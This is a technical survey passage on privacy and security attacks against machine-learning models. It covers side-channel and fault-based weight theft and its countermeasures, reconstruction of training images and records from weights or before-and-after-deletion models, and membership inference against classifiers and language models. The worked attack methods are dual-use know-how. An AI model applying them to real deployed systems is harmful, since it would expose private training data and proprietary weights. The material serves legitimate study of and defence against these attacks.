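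The attacker repeatedly runs a program on the machine that hosts the network until enough of the weights' bits have leaked. They then train a substitute network, with a penalty that keeps each weight close to what its leaked bits indicate. For example, an 8-bit signed weight that starts with 01 must lie between 64 and 127. Training fills in the bits that didn't leak, so the substitute is only partly recovered from the original.

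According to Coqueret and colleagues, *DeepSteal* worked on 8-bit versions of ResNet-34 and VGG-11 but requires some of the training or test data. They also describe a fault attack on a small convolutional network that, like *DeepSteal*, recovers some bits and finds the rest by training. In that attack, the attacker needs full control of a device to locate the weights in memory.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

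Masking splits each secret into random parts, so no single part reveals anything about it. Suppose a chip calculates modulo 256, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 256. It can store a weight of 3 as 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 modulo 256. To multiply the weight by 5, it multiplies each part separately and gets 232 and 39. These add up to 271, or 15 modulo 256, the right answer. The chip picks a new random split for each computation, so the power drawn at any one moment no longer depends on the weight. Masking doubles the number of multiplications, and ReLU needs a more complicated calculation because neither part shows the sign of the original value. An attacker can still combine measurements of both parts, but generally needs many more traces.

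Shuffling performs a layer's multiplications in a new random order each time. With 100 multiplications, the one that uses the target weight occurs at a given moment in only 1% of traces. The correlation falls by a factor of 100, so the attacker needs about 10,000 times as many traces. If the attacker adds up the signal over all 100 moments, they need only about 100 times as many.

Batina and colleagues warn that masking could slow a network substantially, and that both methods need a true random number generator, which takes up chip area and time. They leave measuring these overheads to later work. For 16-bit networks, *BarraCUDA* suggests starting each running sum from the neuron's bias instead of zero, which adds less overhead. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to 2³². Metal shielding would block an antenna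 across the room, but someone who owns the device can remove the shielding.

Confidential-computing hardware protects a program from the operator of the machine that runs it by isolating the program from other software and encrypting data that leave the protected area. If the hardware encrypts main memory, a rowhammer attack would leak only encrypted bits. Encrypting and decrypting take time, so the program runs more slowly when the weights often cross the boundary of the protected area. Encryption doesn't stop power analysis, because the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them. It doesn't necessarily hide patterns of memory use either. Batina and colleagues cite an attack in which a hostile operating system extracted sensitive data from protected applications.

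Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would stop these leaks. In 2021, Méndez Real and Salvador considered it too slow for practical use.

### Data-centre hardware

None of these experiments recovered weights from a data-centre GPU. The closest was the RTX 4090 test, which used a desktop card and gave the attacker seven of every eight weights.

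*BarraCUDA* suggests that an attacker might extend the attack to larger GPUs by first locating the chip's processing blocks and then measuring each one, perhaps with several probes at once. The Orin Nano has eight blocks, while large data-centre GPUs have more than a hundred. The weights of large models are also spread over several GPUs, and the attacker would need to probe all of them.

Correlation analysis also requires known inputs, but a commercial service often processes many customers' requests together, so an attacker may not know all the inputs. *Kraken* detected leakage from batches of up to 128 inputs, but every input in a batch was the same. A language model's customers can send only text, so they can't set chosen inputs to zero.

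Depth may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* notes that GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 transformer layers, while the simulated attack with perfect instruments failed on a network with 21 layers. The paper concludes that less noise and more traces are unlikely to be enough, and that full recovery would take new methods.

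## Reconstructing training examples from the weights alone

Training-data reconstruction means computing training examples from a trained network. The attacker needs the weights and the architecture, but no queries to the owner or copy of the data. The attack works because long training brings the weights close to satisfying an equation that contains the training examples, which the attacker can try to solve for. Researchers have recovered recognisable images this way, but from small networks trained on at most 5,000 images.

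### A linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights θ puts an input x in class +1 if θ·x is positive and in class −1 if it is negative. Many choices of θ may classify the training set correctly. Gradient descent with the usual classification loss gradually turns θ towards the direction with the largest margin, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The shortest θ for which y(θ·x) ≥ 1 for every training example x with label y points in this direction.

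Suppose the training set is the single example (3, 4), with label +1. The shortest θ that satisfies 3θ₁ + 4θ₂ ≥ 1 is (3, 4)/25 = (0.12, 0.16). An attacker who has this θ can recover the example by dividing θ by its squared length, ‖θ‖² = 0.04, which gives (3, 4).

An attacker may be unable to recover even two training examples from the weights. If the training set is (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label +1, the constraints are θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is θ = (1, 1). The single example (½, ½) with the same label gives the constraint θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 2, whose shortest solution is also (1, 1). The attacker therefore can't tell from the weights which training set was used. The false example is the average of the two real ones, and attacks on larger networks fail in the same way.

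### The stationarity condition

For a network f(x; θ) with one output, the corresponding problem is to minimise ½‖θ‖² while keeping yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example. At a solution, no small change can shorten θ without breaking a constraint. The gradient of ½‖θ‖² is θ itself, so θ must be a combination of the constraints' gradients, with coefficients that are zero or positive:

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

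This is the stationarity condition. The coefficient λᵢ is zero unless yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) is exactly 1, which means the example lies on the margin. Only those examples, which are closest to the decision boundary, contribute to θ. For a linear classifier, ∇f(x; θ) is just x, so θ is a weighted sum of examples. For (3, 4), λ is 0.04.

The training process suggests why this should happen. With the logistic loss, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of yᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ) for every example. The multiple is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)), where mᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) is the example's margin. Late in training, the multiple for an example with m = 10 is about 148 times the multiple for one with m = 15. The examples with the smallest margins therefore contribute almost everything that training adds to the weights.

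Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, built the first attack on this condition. They rely on theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, which make several assumptions:

- Multiplying every parameter by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. This is true of ReLU networks that have no connections skipping a layer and no biases after the first layer.
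- There are two classes, and the loss is logistic or exponential.
- Training takes infinitely small steps and at some point classifies every example correctly.
- Training never stops. The weights keep growing, and only their direction converges.

The growing length of θ doesn't prevent the condition from holding, because the condition also holds for any positive multiple of θ, with different values of λ. But real training takes finite steps and stops, so the resulting parameters can satisfy the condition only approximately.

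The condition gives one equation for each parameter. Haim and colleagues' main network for colour photographs has about 4.07 million parameters. Each of its 500 training images adds 3,072 pixel values and one λ to the unknowns, for a total of about 1.54 million. Having more equations than unknowns makes reconstruction plausible but doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

### Searching for inputs that fit the weights

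The attacker does not know how many training examples there were, so Haim and colleagues use at least twice as many candidates as the likely number. The candidates start as random noise, half with label +1 and half with −1, and each has a random λ. The search then minimises

‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖²,

plus penalties for negative values of λ and for pixels outside the permitted range. This is ordinary gradient descent, except that the weights stay fixed and the images change. Surplus candidates don't prevent a solution, because their λ can fall to zero or they can duplicate other candidates. One practical problem is that ∇f contains the slope of ReLU, which is either 0 or 1 and so gives the search no direction to move in. The researchers substitute a smooth curve for it.

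The first test used 20 points on a circle, with alternating labels. Starting from 100 random candidates and with no prior knowledge of the data, the search found all 20 points, with some noise. An older method, which looks for inputs that maximize or minimize the network's output, found seven.

The image experiments used two networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and trained on 500 images. One separated odd from even MNIST digits, and the other separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Training ran for a million passes over the data. The MNIST network classified 88.0% of new images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 77.6%.

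The researchers compared each training image with its best reconstruction using SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, and treated a score above about 0.4 as a good reconstruction. The attack recovered dozens of slightly noisy but clearly recognisable images. By comparison, at most three or four of the 1,000 first-layer neurons had weights that looked like a training image.

These counts overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers used the training images to find the good reconstructions. They ran the search 100 times with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidates for each network, many of them noise. The experiment shows that the weights contain the images, but an attacker would still have to pick them out from the other candidates.

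The attack worked despite some departures from the theory, including on networks trained in batches of 50 images, on one with biases in every layer, and after only 10,000 passes. It was more sensitive to the starting weights, and reconstructions were noticeably worse with standard ones, even for networks trained on 10 or 50 images. The main experiments used first-layer starting weights close to zero, which probably speeds up convergence to the stationarity condition.

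### More classes, other losses and larger images

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) removed several of these restrictions. For more than two classes, it replaced yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) with the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. The attack worked better with more classes, probably because more examples then lie on a margin. An earlier paper on the same work, *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023), also attacked a network trained on ten times as many images.

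| Training set | Neurons per hidden layer | Images with SSIM above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | 1,000 | 40 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images, ten classes | 1,000 | 101 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, 100 classes | 10,000 | A few dozen |

The attack recovered 20% of the training images from the ten-class network, but only around 1% from the network with the largest training set. It recovered all the images from networks trained on only ten images, even when the hidden layers had just a few dozen neurons. The ten-class network was a poor classifier, with 32% accuracy on new images.

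Their most important extension concerns weight decay, a common training option that adds a penalty of (c/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. When training converges, the gradient of the total is zero, which gives

θ = −(1/c) Σ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ),

where ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. This has the same form as the stationarity condition but needs far fewer assumptions. It holds for any differentiable loss and any architecture with one output, and it doesn't require training to go on for ever. The researchers used it to recover images from networks trained with squared error and other regression losses. Examples with a high loss were easier to recover, which makes sense because ℓ′ᵢ gives them a larger share of the weights.

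Weight decay also made the attack work with standard starting weights and on a small convolutional network, where the 2022 method had failed. At some settings, it yielded many more good reconstructions than near-zero starting weights had. A developer who uses weight decay to improve a model may therefore make its training data easier to recover.

Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked a more realistic kind of model in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. Developers with little data often pass their images through a large public model, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and train only a small classifier on the embeddings. Oz and colleagues trained such classifiers on 100 photographs of food or of plants and animals, using four public models that each produce 768 numbers per image. Most of the classifiers were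 over 95% accurate on new photographs.

The attack first reconstructs the embeddings from the small classifier's weights. It then searches for an image that the public model would turn into each embedding. Many results closely resembled training photographs, but quality depended on the public model. Embeddings from DINO and ViT gave the best images. For CLIP, the researchers needed an image generator, whose output often showed the right kind of object without matching the original photograph. Here the generator supplied much of the detail, so a convincing image is weak evidence that the classifier's weights contained it.

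Turning one embedding into an image took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and the search produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidates per classifier. In the main experiments, Oz and colleagues again used the real training data to choose which candidates to convert. They also proposed a method an attacker could use, which groups similar candidates and converts one representative from each group.

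### Many datasets for the same weights

Haim and colleagues could not explain why their search finds real images even though nothing guarantees a unique solution. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that the solution is usually far from unique. As long as the same neurons are on, ∇f changes linearly with the input. Two training examples that have the same label and switch on the same neurons can therefore be merged into a weighted average without changing the sum in the stationarity condition. Conversely, one example can be split into two on either side of it. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be merged into (½, ½), which can be split back into the original pair.

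The false examples can lie arbitrarily far from the real ones if the training data do not vary in every direction. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black. Each first-layer neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training images, so at an exact solution the weight on a corner pixel is zero and the pixel does not affect the network's output. One real image could then split into two false ones, with corner values of 1,000 and −1,000, that fit the weights equally well. An attacker who knows that pixels lie between 0 and 1 can reject both. Refael and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is unreliable without such knowledge.

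They tested this by making the attacker's starting point worse. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the search at various distances. The further the starting distance was from 1, the worse the reconstructions became, although the search fitted the weights about equally well each time. They also shifted every pixel of the CIFAR images by a constant unknown to the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed. Many of the results looked like averages of several training images, as the theory predicts.

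Refael and colleagues suggest secretly shifting the data as a defence, but warn that an attacker might infer the data's range from the model. The stationarity condition suggests how. In the first layer, a neuron's weights are Σ cᵢxᵢ and its bias is Σ cᵢ, with the same coefficients cᵢ. Dividing the weights by the bias gives an average of the training images weighted by the cᵢ, some of which are negative. Shifting every image by 5 shifts this average by exactly 5, so an attacker could detect a large shift from these parameters if the network satisfied the condition exactly.

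The theory and the earlier experiments also seem to disagree about longer training. Refael and colleagues argue that a network closer to an exact solution is harder to attack, because its examples can be split further apart, but Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved reconstructions. Both can be true, because the theorem shows only that false solutions exist, and a search may not find them. In the experiments that succeeded, the attacker started with values of roughly the right size and knew the permitted range, which was often enough to lead the search to real images.

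Built-in symmetries make reconstruction more ambiguous. If a network always gives an image and its mirror image the same output, both fit the weights equally well. Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, found that the standard attack then tends towards a blurred average of the two. Adding a preference for natural-looking images to the attack reduced the average dissimilarity score from 0.464 to 0.285 for a network trained on 50 digits.

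### When the weights do determine the data

Other researchers have found networks whose weights allow only one answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, studied networks with one hidden layer and the activation t^α, where α is a whole number. The result depends on α:

| Activation | What the stationarity condition determines |
|---|---|
| t | Only the sum Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ |
| t² | Only the matrix Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ |
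| t³ or higher | Every example on the margin, if the network is wide enough |

With t², for instance, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same matrix as (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). With t³, averaging two examples changes the equations, so the merging trick fails. The proof also assumes that the examples have length 1 and are linearly independent.

This doesn't contradict Refael and colleagues, because ReLU, which allows merging, isn't one of these activations. The width requirement is also severe. For t³ and inputs of d numbers, the hidden layer needs at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, or about 4.7 million for a CIFAR image.

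In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) proved a different guarantee for networks in which only the last layer is trained and the first keeps its random starting values. If the network is wide enough, the best-fitting candidates include a close match for each training example, with an error smaller than the distance between any two examples. Previous guarantees required an infinitely wide network. The theorem assumes that the attacker finds the best possible fit, which no search is guaranteed to find, and that all examples have the same known length. Knowing that length is the kind of prior knowledge that Refael and colleagues consider essential.

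The attack uses the difference between the starting and final weights, so the attacker needs both. This is realistic when a developer fine-tunes a public model, because the public weights are the starting point. In experiments on ReLU networks trained on 10 or 100 CIFAR images, reconstruction improved as the networks got wider and still worked reasonably well on networks with five layers.

### The effect of the optimiser

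All the attacks above assume plain gradient descent, but developers often use other update rules (optimisers), most commonly Adam, which scales each weight's step separately. Without weight decay, an idealised version of Adam keeps the largest single weight small instead of the length of θ. For the example (3, 4), this gives θ = (1/7, 1/7) instead of the (0.12, 0.16) from gradient descent. The examples (1, 6) and (6, 1) also give θ = (1/7, 1/7), so an attacker can learn from the weights that both coordinates are positive and add up to 7, but not what they are.

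In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) worked out the corresponding conditions for Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix about equally strong in every direction. They trained networks on 500 images with each optimiser and attacked them without any penalty on pixel values. The table gives the average SSIM of the 30 best reconstructions.

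| Optimiser | MNIST, two classes | CIFAR-10, two classes | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.431 | 0.551 | 0.534 |
| Gradient descent | 0.346 | 0.229 | 0.383 |
| Adam | 0.249 | 0.138 | 0.207 |

Muon's lead is partly due to speed. It reached a very low loss in 10,000 steps, while gradient descent needed a million. When the researchers trained every network to an even lower loss on 100 images and penalised impossible pixel values, gradient descent scored 0.623, close to Muon's 0.698, while Adam remained at 0.149.

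The results for Muon show that an attack can succeed without an explicit rule about pixel values. But Refael and colleagues also count a well-chosen starting point as prior knowledge, so the results are not a clear counterexample to their claim. The two papers share two authors, Refael and Lindenbaum.

Habani and colleagues point out that Adam's resistance to reconstruction is not guaranteed. Their theory also leaves out weight decay. If the weight-decay penalty is part of the loss, the weight-decay condition holds wherever the gradient of the total loss is zero, whichever optimiser is used. Adam would then lose the protection the theory describes, at least in networks that converge fully.

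### An attacker who knows every record but one

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) gave the attacker much more information. Their attacker has the weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one, and tries to reconstruct that record. They chose such a powerful attacker because a defence that works against it also works against weaker ones.

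For linear and logistic regression, an attacker who knows the model and all but one of the training records can calculate the missing record exactly. Suppose a company fits a line to three records, (0, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 3), by least squares and gets y = 1.5x + 0.5. At the best fit, the errors r = y − 1.5x − 0.5 add up to zero, and so do the products r·x. An attacker who knows the line and the first two records can calculate their errors, −0.5 and 1. The three errors add up to zero, so the third is −0.5. The two known products add up to 1, so the third product, −0.5·x, is −1 and x = 2. The line predicts 3.5 there, and adding the error gives y = 3.

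Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues train a second network to reconstruct the missing record. The attacker trains many copies of the target model, each on the known records plus a different substitute for the missing one. The second network learns to predict the substitute from each copy's weights. Given the target model's weights, it then estimates the missing record.

The attack produced close likenesses of individual training images from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 55,000 parameters. Knowing the network's random starting weights improved the results considerably, but the attack did not require knowing the order of the training batches. The substitute data did not have to come from the same source as the training data.

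### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

An attacker who has two versions of a model may not need to know the other records individually. Suppose the owner of the record (2, 3) asks the company to delete it. The company refits the line to the remaining two records and gets y = 3x. The attacker knows the weights (slope and intercept) before the deletion, θ = (1.5, 0.5), and after it, θ′ = (3, 0).

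Subtracting the two sets of best-fit equations gives

H(θ − θ′) = r·(x, 1),

where r is the deleted record's error under the old line. The matrix H contains only totals for the remaining records, in this case the sum of x², the sum of x and the number of records. Its rows are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the left-hand side is (−1, −0.5). The second entry gives r = −0.5, and dividing the first by it gives x = 2. The old line then gives y = 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.

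The deletion exposes the record it was meant to protect. An attacker could estimate H from public data about similar people, although errors in the estimate would carry over to the reconstructed record. Deleting several records at once gives some protection, because the difference then reveals only a sum over them.

For neural networks, the risk depends on how the owner deletes the record. Retraining from new random starting weights changes every weight for reasons unrelated to the record, which hides most of its effect. Adjusting the existing weights with a gradient step that reduces the record's influence takes less computation but can be much worse for privacy. If the step uses that record alone, it changes each first-layer neuron's bias by some number and its weights by that number times the input x. For example, if the weights change by (0.06, 0.08) and the bias by 0.02, the deleted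 input was (0.06/0.02, 0.08/0.02) = (3, 4).

### Whether a stolen copy is good enough

Haim and colleagues suggested, but did not test, combining their attack with parameter recovery, so that an outsider could first extract the weights through queries and then reconstruct the training data. One difficulty is that queries recover a ReLU network only up to the order and scale of its neurons. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect the reconstruction, but rescaling them does, because it can change the network's gradients without changing its outputs.

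The stationarity condition itself gives the correct scale. Let a be a hidden neuron's incoming weights, including its bias, and let c be its outgoing weights. Multiplying a by s and dividing c by s never changes the output, so the derivative of the output with respect to s is zero. At s = 1, this means that for every input

a·∇ₐf = c·∇_c f.

Multiplying both sides of a·∇ₐf = c·∇_c f by λᵢyᵢ and summing over the training examples gives a·a = c·c, because the stationarity condition makes the weighted sums of ∇ₐf and ∇_c f equal to a and c. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights therefore have the same norm.

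If the one-neuron network f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x) is trained on the single example (2.4, 3.2) with label +1, the solution with a margin of 1 is w = (0.3, 0.4) and v = 0.5, both with norm 0.5. An attacker might instead recover the equivalent network w = (0.6, 0.8) and v = 0.25, whose norms are 1 and 0.25. Halving w and doubling v makes the norms equal and restores the original weights. The stationarity condition then gives w = λvx with λ = v² = 0.25, so x = w/(λv) = w/0.125 = (2.4, 3.2).

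In a deeper network, rescaling one neuron unbalances its neighbours, so the attacker must repeat the adjustment until every neuron is balanced. If the attacker knows the output only up to an overall positive factor, as can happen with label-only attacks, the attacker recovers a multiple of θ. That multiple satisfies the condition equally well for networks that meet Haim and colleagues' assumptions.

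Balancing is less exact for networks that have not converged. In gradient descent with very small steps, a·a and c·c grow by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains. In Haim and colleagues' networks, the initial difference is about 2 for each first-layer neuron, because the incoming weights start close to zero and the outgoing weights have standard starting values. Balancing would wrongly remove this difference. The attacker could instead treat each neuron's scale as another unknown, which would add only 2,000 unknowns to about 1.5 million. Weight decay shrinks the difference during training, so stolen copies of networks trained with it should be easier to correct.

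Errors in the copied weights have much the same effect as incomplete training, because the real examples no longer satisfy the equation exactly. This matters less for a precise query attack, such as the 2020 one, whose errors of around 10⁻⁹ are tiny compared with the gap that ordinary training leaves. The power measurements on microcontrollers are less promising because they recovered weights only to within about 0.01. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, standard starting weights are typically about 0.045, so the error would be more than a fifth of that.

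A distilled model is unsuitable for this attack, however well it imitates the original. Its weights satisfy a stationarity condition for the inputs the attacker used to train it, so the attack would reconstruct the attacker's own data.

An attacker who has only some of the layers can learn much less. The first layer's weights are sums of training examples, so they reveal which directions the data vary in. Tansley and colleagues used the change in these weights to narrow the search, which roughly halved the width needed for good reconstructions in a synthetic test. They then fitted only the last layer's weights, which worked better in wide networks than fitting every layer's weights. But they still needed the layers in between to calculate the last layer's input for each candidate. An attacker who has only the last layer of a commercial language model cannot calculate that input.

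## Inferring who and what was in the training set

Reconstruction has worked only on small networks. An attacker who already has a record, such as a patient's file, can try an easier attack called membership inference, which tests whether the record was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training set also learns the diagnosis. Other attacks look for facts about the dataset as a whole, such as how much of it came from each kind of source.

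### Measuring an attack

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker has to say whether the record was in the training set.

The simplest attack uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so the attacker calls a record a member of the training set if its loss is below some threshold. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy, this attack was right 60% of the time, but it was good only at recognising non-members. Every image in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member. Among the 1% with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, only 48% were members.

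Average accuracy does not show this difference. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone, but the second is practically useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. This is the share of members the attack still finds when its threshold is strict enough that it wrongly flags only, say, one non-member in 1,000. The loss attack scores 0% by this measure.

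Many studies instead report the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can mislead in the same way as accuracy.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

A low loss may mean that the model trained on the record, or just that the record is easy. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) separates the two by comparing the target with models that the attacker trains:

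1. The attacker collects similar data and trains many reference models on random subsets, so that half of the models see the record and half don't.
2. For each model, the attacker notes the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that didn't.
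4. The attacker queries the target and divides the height of the first curve at the target's value by the height of the second.
5. If the ratio is above the threshold, the attacker calls the record a member.

Suppose the target model gives the correct label a probability of 0.97 for each of two photographs, which is 3.48 in log-odds. All the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| Photograph | Average with it in training | Average without it | Ratio |
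|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 4 | 1 | 18.7 |
| Typical | 4 | 3.5 | 0.87 |

The same output from the target is strong evidence that the unusual photograph was in the training set, but very weak evidence that the typical one was not. A version of the test that needs less compute trains only models without the record and checks how unusual the target's confidence would be among them. For the unusual photograph, about 0.7% of such models would be as confident as the target.

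At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members for CIFAR-10, 27.6% for CIFAR-100 and 1.4% for a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. Unusual records, such as mislabelled images, were much easier to detect than typical ones. The reliability of a positive result also depends on the share of candidates that are members. At the CIFAR-10 rates, if half the candidates are members, about 99% of flagged records are members. If only 1% of the candidates are members, more than half of the flagged records are false alarms.

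### The case that the loss is enough

LiRA needs only the target's confidence in the correct label. Someone who has the weights can also calculate the gradient of the loss on each record. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, reasoned that training pushes these gradients towards zero for members, and trained a second network to tell members from non-members by their gradients. On a public CIFAR-100 classifier, this network was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for an attack using the classifier's outputs. Hidden-layer outputs gave no better accuracy than the final outputs. These are average accuracies, and the output attack was weaker than LiRA.

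A theoretical result soon suggested that the weights shouldn't help at all. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, assume that training produces weights θ with a probability proportional to exp(−loss/T), where the loss is the total over the training set and T measures how random the training is. Let ℓ(θ) be the loss on the record in question and R(θ) the total loss on the other training records. The probability of θ is then

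with the record: exp(−(R(θ) + ℓ(θ))/T) / Z₁

without the record: exp(−R(θ)/T) / Z₀

where the constants Z₁ and Z₀ make each set of probabilities add up to one. The best possible test depends on the ratio of the two, and dividing cancels R(θ):

ratio = exp(−ℓ(θ)/T) · Z₀/Z₁ = exp((τ − ℓ(θ))/T), with τ = T·ln(Z₀/Z₁).

The threshold τ is roughly the loss that models trained without the record have on it, and it doesn't depend on the target model's weights. The weights affect the result only through the loss ℓ(θ), so an attacker who can see the loss gains nothing from also seeing θ. For example, if τ = 1.2, ℓ = 0.2 and T = 0.5, the ratio is e² ≈ 7.4, which turns even odds into an 88% probability of membership. The attacker still has to estimate τ for each record, and uses reference models to do so.

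The result has been influential. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still treats attacks on outputs as nearly as effective as attacks on weights. But the theorem compares attacks that use the weights with attacks that use the exact loss, which many services don't reveal. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) attacks language models that return only text, and has to sample many continuations to estimate probabilities that someone with the weights could calculate in one pass. Leaked weights would therefore help an attacker against such a service even if the theorem held exactly.

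### The objection from stochastic gradient descent

In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue that ordinary training doesn't produce the distribution the theorem assumes. That distribution fits a special procedure with shrinking steps and carefully designed random noise. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, takes steps that don't shrink to zero, and its noise comes from the choice of examples in each batch. Suri and colleagues also make assumptions, including that the loss is bowl-shaped near the end of training and that removing one record doesn't change its shape. They derive a probability for θ that also depends on the gradient and curvature of the loss. An attacker needs the weights to calculate these.

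The most important new terms amount to a comparison of distances. Let θ_in be the bottom of the bowl when the training set contains the record, and θ_out the bottom when it doesn't. Training leaves the weights scattered around one of these points, so the attacker calculates

‖θ − θ_out‖² − ‖θ − θ_in‖².

If θ_in = (3, 1), θ_out = (2, 1) and the actual weights are (2.9, 1.2), the result is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.8. The weights are closer to θ_in, which suggests membership. The attacker can estimate both points without retraining, by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the inverse of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This calculation gives the step from θ to the bottom of the bowl, and the inverse Hessian attack is named after it. The gradient is a sum over the training set, so the attacker must know every other training record, like the informed adversary in Balle and colleagues'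 reconstruction attack.

The table compares it with LiRA on small models.

| Data and model | LiRA: AUC | Inverse Hessian: AUC | LiRA: members found | Inverse Hessian: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, 32 hidden neurons | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Clothing pictures, 6 hidden neurons | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| Odd and even digits, linear model | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |

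The last two columns are for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The inverse Hessian attack was far better on shopping records, slightly better on clothing and slightly worse on digits, although the digit model best matched its assumptions.

The inverse Hessian attack's advantage might have come from knowing all the other records instead of from the weights. To check, Suri and colleagues gave an output-based attack the same knowledge and 100 reference models for each record. On a smaller set of shopping records, its AUC was 0.737, against 0.791 for the inverse Hessian attack and 0.767 for ordinary LiRA. This supports their explanation that the advantage came from the weights, but doesn't settle it, because the best possible output-based attack might do better than the two they tried.

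The attack is of little use so far to someone holding stolen weights. It performs much worse if the attacker doesn't know the other training records, and it also requires the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Suri and colleagues present it as a tool for owners auditing their own models, who already have the training data and don't want to set any aside for reference models. They show that the 2019 theorem doesn't cover ordinary training, but they leave open how much more the weights can reveal.

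### Large-scale tests on language models

Training even one reference model for a large language model is expensive, so most researchers have used attacks that don't need one. Some reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they took members from text written before the model's training cutoff and non-members from text written after it. An attack can do well on such a test just by recognising newer material. When members and non-members come from the same source, the same attacks often barely beat guessing.

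*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacks or the models were responsible by training over 4,000 reference models on web text and running LiRA at full strength. The models followed the GPT-2 design, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

| Model and training | AUC |
|---|---|
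| 10 million parameters, one pass over the data | 0.592 |
| 85 million, one pass | 0.699 |
| 302 million, one pass | 0.689 |
| 1,018 million, one pass | 0.553 |
| 140 million, ten passes | 0.797 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing but stayed below an AUC of 0.7 under typical conditions, in which the model trains on each text once and the amount of data suits its size. With less data, the AUC could exceed 0.7 even after one pass, reaching 0.753 for a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 1 million texts instead of the usual 7 million. Repetition also increased exposure, and training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts used late in training were also easier to detect.

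For many individual texts in the training set, LiRA's chance of a correct identification was close to 50%, and changing the random seed could flip the answer. This is a problem for anyone trying to prove that a company trained on a particular document.

Detecting a text is also different from extracting it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were. The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most exposed member, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting those 50 tokens.

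### Training the model further to test it

Someone who has the weights can also test whether a text was in the training set by changing them and measuring the effect. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) adjusts a language model to make a text slightly less likely, then measures how much the model's response changes. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), Yin, Morris and colleagues do the reverse with a method called ADRA, which trains the model to reproduce candidate texts, on the theory that it will learn to reproduce its original training data more readily.

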